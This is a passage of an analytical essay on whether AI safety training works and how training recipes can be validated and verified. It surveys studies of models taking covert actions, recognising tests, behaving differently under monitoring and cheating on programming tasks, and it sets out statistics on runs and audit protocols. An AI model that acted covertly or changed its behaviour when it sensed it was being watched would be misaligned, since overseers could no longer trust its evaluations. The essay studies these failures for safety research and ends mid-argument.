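In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of models that nobody had deliberately made deceptive. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles forbade covert actions and required the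 models to report problems openly.

To see whether the lesson carried over, the team used 26 evaluations that other researchers had built separately from the training tasks:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4 percent | 14.2 percent |

Covert actions fell about 30-fold, but some rare, serious failures remained. Deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use fell only by about half. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

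One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. After the training, they mentioned being evaluated more often, and this awareness affected their behaviour. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted them.

If o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test and otherwise kept its old rate of 13 percent, it would have to recognise about 97 percent of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4 percent. That seems too high for recognition to be the whole explanation, though a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. Recognition could still hide a meaningful part of the remaining problem. If o3 recognised half of the tests and never acted covertly on those, its rate on the rest would be 0.8 percent, twice the published figure.

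Test recognition also grows without any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied an earlier stage of o3's development, when reinforcement learning was improving its general abilities. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. They also compared how often the model reasoned more broadly about how someone might grade or monitor it at the end of that stage and in the released o3.

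The results varied by test. In a test where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples and bad actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a test where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and bad actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model in the log test started to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

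These models had at least not learned to resist correction. In his talk on the 2025 study, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research calls this the easy case and Hubinger's the harder one.

### Evidence that safety training works

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic's research blog, August 2026). AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights, and each attempt took about half an hour on one processor.

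For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A benchmark's score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

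For all ten failures, the best method outperformed the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI model invented new scenarios to try to provoke the bad behaviour. Gains from training against a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so the variety of the tests seems to matter.

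The researchers then tried the approach on a far more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once for about 60 hours. Their best solution used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agents had to discard any solution that made the model better at recognising tests, which guards against one of the problems in the OpenAI study.

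Chen and colleagues' choice of cases limits what their study shows about hidden traits. For each failure, they used a model that already showed it clearly on every benchmark, leaving room for improvement. The study is therefore good evidence that training can remove faults that tests reveal, but it offers no evidence about faults that no test reveals. The researchers name unknown and rare failures as a problem for their method. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

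OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives some reason to doubt that last point. It tested midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, on copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 invented documents in which AI systems choose to behave well, another trained on the same number in which they choose to behave badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then went through the same training in reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training.

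On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In most chat tests, the model with good documents and the model with bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. On agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The bad documents had mostly lost their effect by the time the model acted as an agent, which is reassuring about bad data. The good documents lost their effect too, so a developer could not rely on this stage to make a model safe. The researchers tested only one collection of documents and one point at which to add them, and they did not check whether the documents had made the models better at recognising tests. They also ran each condition only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

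### Why agreement between runs cannot rule out a shared trait

If every run shares a flaw that the test misses, repeating the training recipe won't reveal it, and the extra passes can make the recipe look safer than it is.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a recipe leaves a hidden trait in every model it produces, and a 30 percent chance that the safety test includes a situation that brings it out. A model without the trait always passes. If the first model passes, the chance that the recipe has the problem falls to

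(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2 percent

If nine more models pass the same test, the chance is still 7.2 percent. Wrongly treating the ten passes as independent evidence would replace 0.7 with 0.7<sup>10</sup> and give 0.3 percent.

The sales assistants in *Training Natural Schemers* show how this could happen. Their average gap of 0.95 means they followed the rule at least 95 percent of the time on average when they saw signs of monitoring. To a developer who tested them only under those conditions, all four runs would have seemed to follow the rule reliably and behave alike. All four started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so they already shared the disposition before reinforcement learning strengthened it.

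The runs differed, but only a test without signs of monitoring could show it. For the rule about sensitive subjects, the gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.71 across seeds. For the rule about code checks, one run that stopped early had a gap of only 0.02.

Changing what the runs share is more informative than adding seeds. Repeating only the post-training keeps any trait that came from the base model, and repeating the pretraining on the same data keeps any trait that the data reliably produce. In *Training Natural Schemers*, changing the base model made the effect disappear in one family. Under the strict definition, however, a different base model makes a different recipe, so not finding the trait there would not show that the original recipe is free of it.

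## How many runs it takes to validate a recipe

To validate a recipe against failures its test can detect, a developer has to train many models with it and count how many fail. Testing a single model for longer can't replace the extra training runs, and showing that failures are rare takes far more runs than developers of large models do.

### Runs and prompts

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) separate claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. They released 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds because a finding about the original BERT might be a quirk of that one model. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) applies the same distinction in its statistics, counting each training run as one replication and treating checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements of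 it.

Suppose a developer trains r models with one recipe and tests each on m prompts to estimate how often the recipe's models fail to refuse. Let σ²<sub>between</sub> be the variance of the true failure rate across models, and σ²<sub>within</sub> the variance of a single answer around its own model's rate. Each model's measured rate then has a sampling error with variance σ²<sub>within</sub>/m. Averaging over r independent models divides both sources of variance by r, so the variance of the estimated mean is

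σ²<sub>between</sub>/r + σ²<sub>within</sub>/(r·m)

Adding prompts shrinks only the part that contains m. With one model and an unlimited number of prompts, the variance is still σ²<sub>between</sub>.

The 1-billion-weight models that Chang and colleagues trained give realistic numbers. A single model's failure rate was typically 3.44 percentage points from the average for its data, so σ²<sub>between</sub> is about 0.0012. For yes-or-no answers with a failure rate near one half, σ²<sub>within</sub> is about 0.25. The formula then gives these standard errors for the estimated mean:

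| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 |

Testing on a hundred times more prompts barely reduces the error for a developer who has one model, while spreading the original 10,000 prompts over ten models cuts it by two thirds. A developer who treated the pooled answers from those ten models as 10,000 independent observations would report an error of 0.5 points instead of 1.2.

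The formula applies when each model gets its own random sample of prompts. In practice, evaluators usually give every model the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, all the models score well, and adding more runs doesn't correct the error. To account for this, Sellam and colleagues repeatedly draw separate random samples of seeds and test prompts, recalculate the average each time, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

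How much runs vary also depends on what the developer measures. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 0.57 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both are much smaller than the spread in refusals, although these ten models were a different size from the ones tested for refusals and had no safety training.

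One run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, accepts a single seed for measurements on one model that can be made precise by using many prompts, such as how well a technique for faster text generation works. It rejects a single seed for any claim that a method is stable across runs, because one run can't show how results vary with the seed.

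### What a clean record shows

A regulator may care less about the average failure rate than about the share of runs that produce an unsafe model. If that share is β and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all safe is (1 − β)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of β at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − β)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so β = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

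A recipe with a larger unsafe share would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty.

| Runs, all safe | Upper limit on the unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so halving it takes about twice as many runs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 299 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 1 percent, and with 2,100 prompts the bound is 0.14 percent. These bounds apply only to the model that was tested. A developer who gets 2,100 clean answers from one model still has only one safe run, which is compatible with a recipe that produces an unsafe model in 95 percent of runs.

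The limit on the unsafe share of runs, β, holds only if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and counts every one. If the test catches an unsafe model with probability q, the clean record limits only βq, so the limit on β is the figure in the table divided by q. With 59 clean runs and a test that catches half of the unsafe models, up to 10 percent of runs could be unsafe.

A reliable recipe can also fail validation by bad luck. If one run in a hundred is unsafe, the chance of 59 clean runs in a row is only 55 percent. Choi and colleagues therefore allow for some failures. When k of n runs fail, they find the largest unsafe share β for which the chance of k or fewer failures is at least some set level, here 10 percent. If the user tolerates an unsafe share of 10 percent, a recipe passes with no failures in 22 runs or at most two in 59.

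The number of runs a developer should plan depends on the recipe's true unsafe share. Choi and colleagues calculate that an 80 percent chance of passing requires 22 runs if that share is 1 percent, 65 if it is 3 percent, and 128 if it is 5 percent. Validation therefore takes the most runs for recipes near the tolerance, where the developer most needs the result.

### What four or five runs can show

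*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) had only four or five runs per condition, but its design shows how much so few runs can establish. The study used the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which can become broadly misaligned after it learns to cheat on programming tasks. It tested whether first training the model on invented documents that describe such cheating as acceptable would prevent this misalignment.

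They trained the model on about 56,000 such documents and then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it had to cheat to pass. They ran the reinforcement learning four times on the model that had seen the documents and five times on the original model. They then scored each finished model's misalignment as an average over ten measures.

The documents made the problem worse. The four models that had seen them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other five scored between 0.25 and 0.36. To test whether chance could explain this, Jose and Stastny considered all 126 ways to divide the nine scores into groups of four and five. No other division gives a difference as large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with four and five runs, however many prompts each model answers.

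The error bars in the study's main figure come from pooling evaluation samples across runs. Jose and Stastny point out that this can underestimate the variance between runs, so they repeated the comparisons with one score per run. Their conclusion held because the effect was large compared with the spread. It might not have held in an experiment like Mendi and Bent's, where models from different seeds gave statistically significant results in opposite directions.

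Four or five runs can show that one recipe is worse than another on average if the difference is large, but they provide little information about rare failures. A kind of misbehaviour that appeared in none of four runs could still occur in up to 53 percent of runs.

Jose and Stastny report a single score for the model after it trained on the documents and before reinforcement learning, so all four runs appear to have started from the same model. Their comparison therefore covers chance variation in the reinforcement learning but not in the document training. A second model trained on the same documents might have given a different result.

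### The cost of 59 runs

Each run by Madaan and colleagues used 256 Nvidia A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,000 processor-hours. At that rate, 59 runs would take about 885,000 processor-hours, or nearly five months on the same 256 processors, and 299 runs would take about 4.5 million processor-hours.

Those models were small, and each trained on 210 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Olmo 3 trained on. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took 56 days of work, and repeating that 59 times on the same machines would take about nine years.

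A large model usually comes from one pretraining run, and researchers often can't afford to repeat runs even with small models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs for all its experiments because of the cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also reports single runs for its main experiments, but includes a check with three seeds. The method's average gain on ordinary tasks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points for every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A single run would have been enough to estimate the gain on ordinary tasks, but not to tell whether the method helped or hurt on the grammar test.

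### Small replicas

A developer could run the recipe many times on a much smaller model. Chang and colleagues used about 775 processor-hours to pretrain and safety-train one model with 1 billion weights, so 59 such runs would take about 46,000 hours. These runs take fewer hours than 7-billion-weight runs partly because the processors were newer than A100s.

Relying on small replicas assumes that the large model would fail in the same ways and about as often. Some evidence suggests that small models vary more, in which case the replicas would overstate the large model's variance. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared models of 7 and 32 billion weights trained to write code, with three seeds for each setting. The smaller models' scores varied somewhat more, but the ranking of the settings was the same for every seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy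 varied greatly across eight pretraining seeds at 1.3 billion weights, even with a fixed data order.

The more dangerous error is to miss a failure that appears only in larger models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on narrow bad data and found that only two consistently became broadly misaligned across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, so a developer who saw no misalignment in 59 small replicas could not conclude that the large model had at most a 5 percent chance of becoming misaligned.

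Short runs have the same weakness. After 210 billion tokens, Madaan and colleagues' models still scored at about the level of guessing on the standard form of MMLU. A 13-billion-weight model that the team trained for longer had a jump in its score at around 800 billion tokens. No number of short runs would have shown how much this ability varies between longer runs, because the models did not yet have it.

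### Repeating only the last stages

Repeating only post-training takes much less compute. For Chang and colleagues' largest models, 59 repetitions would take roughly 1,800 processor-hours. If the recipe specifies one exact base model, the calculation for clean runs is valid, and 59 safe results put an upper bound of 5 percent on the unsafe share of further post-training runs on those weights.

A developer who wants to validate the whole recipe has to assume that the pretraining run contributes little to the variation. The evidence on refusals contradicts this, since the pretraining run accounted for about 63 percent of the between-run variance in failure rates. If ρ is that share, then n post-training runs on one base model give as much information about the recipe's average failure rate as

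1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

fully independent runs. With ρ = 0.63, ten post-training runs are worth about 1.5 independent runs, and no number of them is worth more than 1.6. The share itself is uncertain, so these figures are rough.

Repeating post-training can still be expensive at a larger scale. For the Greek fine-tuning experiment on a 35-billion-parameter model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

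Another shortcut is to copy a model late in pretraining and finish it several times. *Metadata Conditioning* took a 1.6-billion-parameter model after 90 percent of its pretraining and completed it three times on different data. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across the three runs. Finishing a model 59 times this way would take about as much compute as seven full runs.

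This approach works only if chance in the first 90 percent of training has little effect on the result. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of an image classifier made late in training also stayed linearly connected, so the small spread among late copies is unsurprising. A fresh run could differ much more.

### Evidence from successive models

Developers also build up a record by releasing one model after another. If ten successive models had all been safe, and each counted as a run of the same recipe, the share of runs that produce an unsafe model would be at most 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only if the recipe stayed the same in every way that matters, the tests were equally good each time, and the record includes models the developer abandoned. A public list of releases leaves out the abandoned models, which are the most likely to have failed.

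Developers change the data, methods and size from one model to the next, so under the strict definition each model comes from a new recipe. Some of what they learn from one model may still apply to the next, since changing the web data had little further effect on which jailbreaks worked on Chang and colleagues' models. The change had more effect on how often the models failed, so a low failure rate in one generation is weaker evidence about the next. A more capable model may also fail in ways its predecessors could not.

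Successive releases also often share a base model, so they are partly repeated measurements of one pretraining run. By the same calculation as for post-training, ten releases spread evenly over three base models would provide about as much evidence as four independent runs, even if nothing else in the recipe had changed.

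## Proving that a recipe was followed

A developer who relies on a record of clean runs also has to prove that the released model came from the same recipe as those runs. The verifier may be an auditor, a regulator or another government, and may not trust the developer's word.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that checked developers by repeating their training and comparing the resulting models would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. Honest developers would also fail this check, because a rerun usually ends in different weights. The paper proposes that the developer record the run as a series of segments, so that a verifier can repeat only some of them.

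### Commitments and replay

The developer must not be able to change the record later. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 version. Publishing the fingerprint commits the developer to that file without revealing its contents, because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

To commit to many files at once, the developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing each file, then hashing the fingerprints in pairs, and repeating until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. If the tree holds 1,024 checkpoints, ten further fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular checkpoint is in the tree with the published root.

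Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, combine such commitments with random replay to check fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced. In outline, a procedure of this kind works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the code, the settings and the starting weights. The seed comes from a formula applied to the data's fingerprints, so the developer cannot pick a convenient one.
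2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment, along with the optimizer's state. Many optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and nobody can resume training accurately without them.
3. After training, the developer commits to the full ordered list of checkpoints. The first must match the declared starting weights and the last must match the released model.
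4. The verifier then picks segments at random.
5. The developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen segment, with the data used between them, and the verifier checks everything against the commitments.
6. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the later one.

The verifier must choose the segments after step 3, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could train honestly on those segments and do anything in the others. Each segment ends at the checkpoint where the next begins, so splicing two runs together leaves a join that no honest training can reproduce.

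### How close a replay has to come

Because of rounding, even an honest replay may not land exactly on the recorded checkpoint, so the verifier needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud take theirs from earlier work on proving ownership of a model. Let W<sub>i−1</sub> and W<sub>i</sub> be the recorded weights at the start and end of segment i, and let Ŵ<sub>i</sub> be the weights that the verifier's replay reaches from W<sub>i−1</sub>. The segment is reproducible if

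Pr[ ‖Ŵ<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>i</sub>‖ / ½(‖Ŵ<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>i−1</sub>‖ + ‖W<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>i−1</sub>‖) < ε ] > 1 − δ

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of weights and the probability is over the hardware's rounding noise. The numerator is the gap between the replay and the record. The denominator is the average distance that the two versions moved during the segment, so the measure does not depend on how fast the model was changing.

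If both versions moved 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the normalized distance is 0.01. Two versions that moved equally far in perpendicular directions would score about 1.41, and the largest possible score is 2. With a smaller ε, the verifier catches more cheating but rejects more honest developers. δ is the share of honest replays that the verifier allows to fail.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by secretly adding data to one segment of a run. They added either 50 percent more text from the same source or 5 percent computer code. In both cases, retraining the segment gave weights further from the recorded checkpoint than honest repeats did.

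### The chance of choosing an altered segment

A replay can only expose a segment that the verifier happens to choose. If a developer altered k of N segments and the verifier replays r of them, chosen at random without repeats, the chance of including at least one altered segment is

1 − C(N − k, r) / C(N, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 altered segments out of 1,000 and 100 replayed, each altered segment has a 90 percent chance of escaping. The chance that all ten escape is slightly below 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, so the verifier catches the developer about 65 percent of the time.

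| Altered segments out of 1,000 | 10 replayed | 100 replayed | 300 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 | 5 percent | 41 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 65 percent | 97 percent |
| 50 | 40 percent | 99.6 percent | over 99.9 percent |

These figures assume that a replay always detects an altered segment. If it detects one only half the time, the 65 percent falls to about 40 percent.

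Random replay works well against a developer who cheats throughout, for example by leaving out a tenth of the safety data, but badly against one who makes a single small change. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research which found that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant. If so, a saboteur can hide the same few samples among more segments in a longer run.

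The verifier can improve the odds by looking for suspicious segments first. An unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints is one sign. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found another in the way models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

average loss on held-out text − loss on d

which should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on d. If the jump is missing, the developer probably did not train on that text at that point. The test can expose skipped data, spliced runs and invented checkpoints. With 1 percent of the data it costs about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any segments that the verifier retrains.

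The overfitting test cannot reveal added data, because the verifier does not know which text to look for. Srivastava and colleagues note that the test also depends on an assumption that may not always hold. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found that the overfitting was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. They add that their whole protocol can miss small additions such as a planted backdoor, and that a developer might disguise an alteration by briefly using a lower learning rate than declared.

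Their protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training. This is a serious gap because many safety recipes use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer could record the model's answers and their rewards, which would let a verifier replay the weight updates. The verifier would still need to check separately that the answers came from the model at that stage of training.

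### Replay with a tolerance for rounding

A tolerance wide enough for rounding differences also allows small deliberate changes. Su and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker could do within it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and chose 100 predictions that it got right but with little confidence. At each training step, the attacker then pushed the model towards a chosen wrong answer by as much as the verifier's check would allow.

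Without any check, 86 of the 100 predictions flipped, and the overfitting test alone did not lower that number. Checking the distance between weights prevented every flip when the verifier replayed one step at a time, but longer segments need a wider tolerance. With 400-step segments, 31 percent flipped, and with 2,000-step segments, all of them did.

OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. At the end of a segment, the verifier computes the gradient on the same batch of data twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the recorded ones. The differences must stay below a limit across the whole range of percentiles, so averaging cannot mask a large change confined to a few weights. Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on ten types of graphics processor, then tripled them. Under this check, none of the 100 predictions flipped, even with segments of 2,000 steps.

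The check also caught every case of four cruder kinds of cheating, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or reusing an old gradient. It rarely rejected honest work. When limits set on one dataset were applied to another, the highest false rejection rate was 1.1 percent.

The scheme adds 14.3 percent to the computation for a modelled run of one million steps when five auditors each replay 5 percent of it. That figure comes from fine-tuning about 25 million of the model's weights. Su and colleagues also trained about 1 billion weights and found that differences between honest runs stayed within the limits.

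The run in that calculation has 500 segments, and the auditors replay 25, so a developer who altered only one would escape detection 95 percent of the time. OVIG relies on a deposit to deter this, and the developer loses some of it if a replay fails. By OVIG's formula, with a 5 percent chance of detection and a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, the penalty has to be roughly 21 times what the cheat is worth to the developer, less the payment for the job. A commercial contractor might accept such terms, but they would be hard to apply to a government that expected a military advantage from cheating.

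The scheme also assumes that most auditors are honest, and it does not keep the data private during an audit. Substantial changes to the model, the training method or the hardware could make the limits invalid.

### Replay with rounding under control

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Two processors nearly always round to the same value, but they can disagree when a number lies close to halfway between two 32-bit values. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in those cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

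With this method, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical weights throughout the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, so a run of 50,000 steps would need about a terabyte.

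Exact agreement makes disputes easy to settle. The auditor repeats the training and compares its Merkle root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the tree, halving the range each time, until they reach the first checkpoint where they disagree. A judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint. The scheme needs at least one honest auditor with enough computing power to repeat the run, but the same logs could in principle also make replays of sampled segments exact.

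The trainer still has a little freedom, because in doubtful cases it could log whichever rounding direction it preferred. But it would have to use the declared data and settings, and Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that a trainer could plant a specific backdoor this way.

### Checking while the model trains

Replaying segments afterwards requires storing many checkpoints and finding a verifier with suitable processors. Liu and Sharma instead do the checking during training. At every update, a program running alongside the training records fingerprints of the data, the optimizer's state, and the weights before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records without breaking the chain. It also immediately repeats a random 1 percent of the updates.

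Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result, called a sketch. An attacker who changes only a few weights will almost certainly change the sketch. Liu and Sharma tried to train a 100-million-weight model to change its output on chosen text without changing the sketch, but the sketch exposed every altered model they produced.

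In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. These runs were split across two processors, where the recording can overlap with the time the processors spend waiting for each other. Anyone can check the finished certificate on an ordinary processor and ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

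If the program repeats each update with a probability of 1 percent, a developer who alters 100 updates has a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one who alters 300 has a 95 percent chance. The developer could avoid the checks by tampering with the program, because it runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can neither extract nor imitate it. That may be enough for their main use, a public leaderboard of research results, but a government's security services would have far more time and skill to break it. Their formal guarantees rely on a stronger cryptographic method for running the program, which they left out of the working system to save time.

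### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a developer show that a committed model resulted from correct training on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the data (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*). The developer rewrites each training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, so nobody has to replay the training. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods as proving the entire path from the data and the seed to the final model.

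The developer does the extra computation for the proof. Srivastava and colleagues report that the 2024 method takes 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes for the same method. Among the newer systems surveyed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the fastest with a stated model size takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for language models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. It covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

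*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for the same kind of fine-tuning, but the survey lists no model size for this result. The method also replaces some of the model's calculations with approximations that are easier to prove.

The delay comes mainly from the number of intermediate values, since a proof has to account for every one. For a single LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model, this took about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total, which the software could handle only one layer at a time. A thousandfold slowdown would be tolerable for a few hundred steps of safety fine-tuning but not for pretraining. At that ratio, a proof for one of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight pretraining runs would take nearly seven years on the same machines.

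Researchers disagree about whether it is practical to prove that a full training run was done as claimed. Liang and colleagues call such a proof prohibitively expensive for the type of model used in language systems. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it can work for the largest models. They also note that current rules based on training compute rely on developers' self-reports. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes replay in isolated rooms, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

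Liang and colleagues instead prove what score a committed model gets on questions that the auditor chooses after the commitment. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations takes 131 seconds, however long training lasted. The proof is evidence about the finished model, but it doesn't show which recipe produced it.

### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that hides a program's data from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program it ran, using a secret key built in at the factory. A developer could train a model inside this area and give the signed statement to a verifier, who would not need to repeat the training or see the weights.

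The method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, although it slows training somewhat, but the verifier must trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor can defeat the whole scheme, and Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI programs running on this kind of hardware. A government would have particular reason to doubt chips made by a rival's industry. Akgül and colleagues add that secure hardware alone cannot settle a dispute about which data went into the model, so the developer still needs commitments to the data.

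| Method | Cost | Largest language model shown | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a tolerance (OVIG) | 14.3 percent more computing, with 5 percent of the run replayed | 4 billion weights, up to about 1 billion of them trained | Most auditors, and the limits on honest differences |
| Replay with rounding controlled (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, plus a full audit | 117 million weights | At least one auditor |
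| Checks during training (Liu and Sharma) | At most 1.19 times as long | 2 billion weights | A disguised program on the developer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Xia and colleagues) | About 1,000 times as long per step | 13 billion weights, only small added matrices trained | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Secure hardware | Some slowdown | Varies with the chip | The manufacturer and every signing key |

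Methods that take less compute require more trust, and those that require the least trust are too slow for pretraining. Replay is the most practical method for large models, but the auditors have to see the data, code and weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggest doing the replay on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, much like the data centre that Scher and Thiergart discuss. The developer would release only fingerprints outside the cluster.

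*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published at Oxford, finds that states could probably verify many international AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

### Origin and behaviour

Segment replay can succeed where a full rerun fails because each segment starts from a recorded checkpoint, so rounding differences can grow only within that segment. They can grow much larger over a whole pretraining run, which probably explains why Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns produced models vulnerable to partly different jailbreaks. If the researchers had recorded every run, a verifier could have replayed segments of each and correctly accepted all the histories.

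A valid proof therefore identifies where a model came from and leaves its dispositions open. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer secretly used a careless recipe, which produces an unsafe model in 30 percent of runs. The declared recipe does so in 5 percent. Before any proof, the chance that the released model is unsafe is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 10 percent

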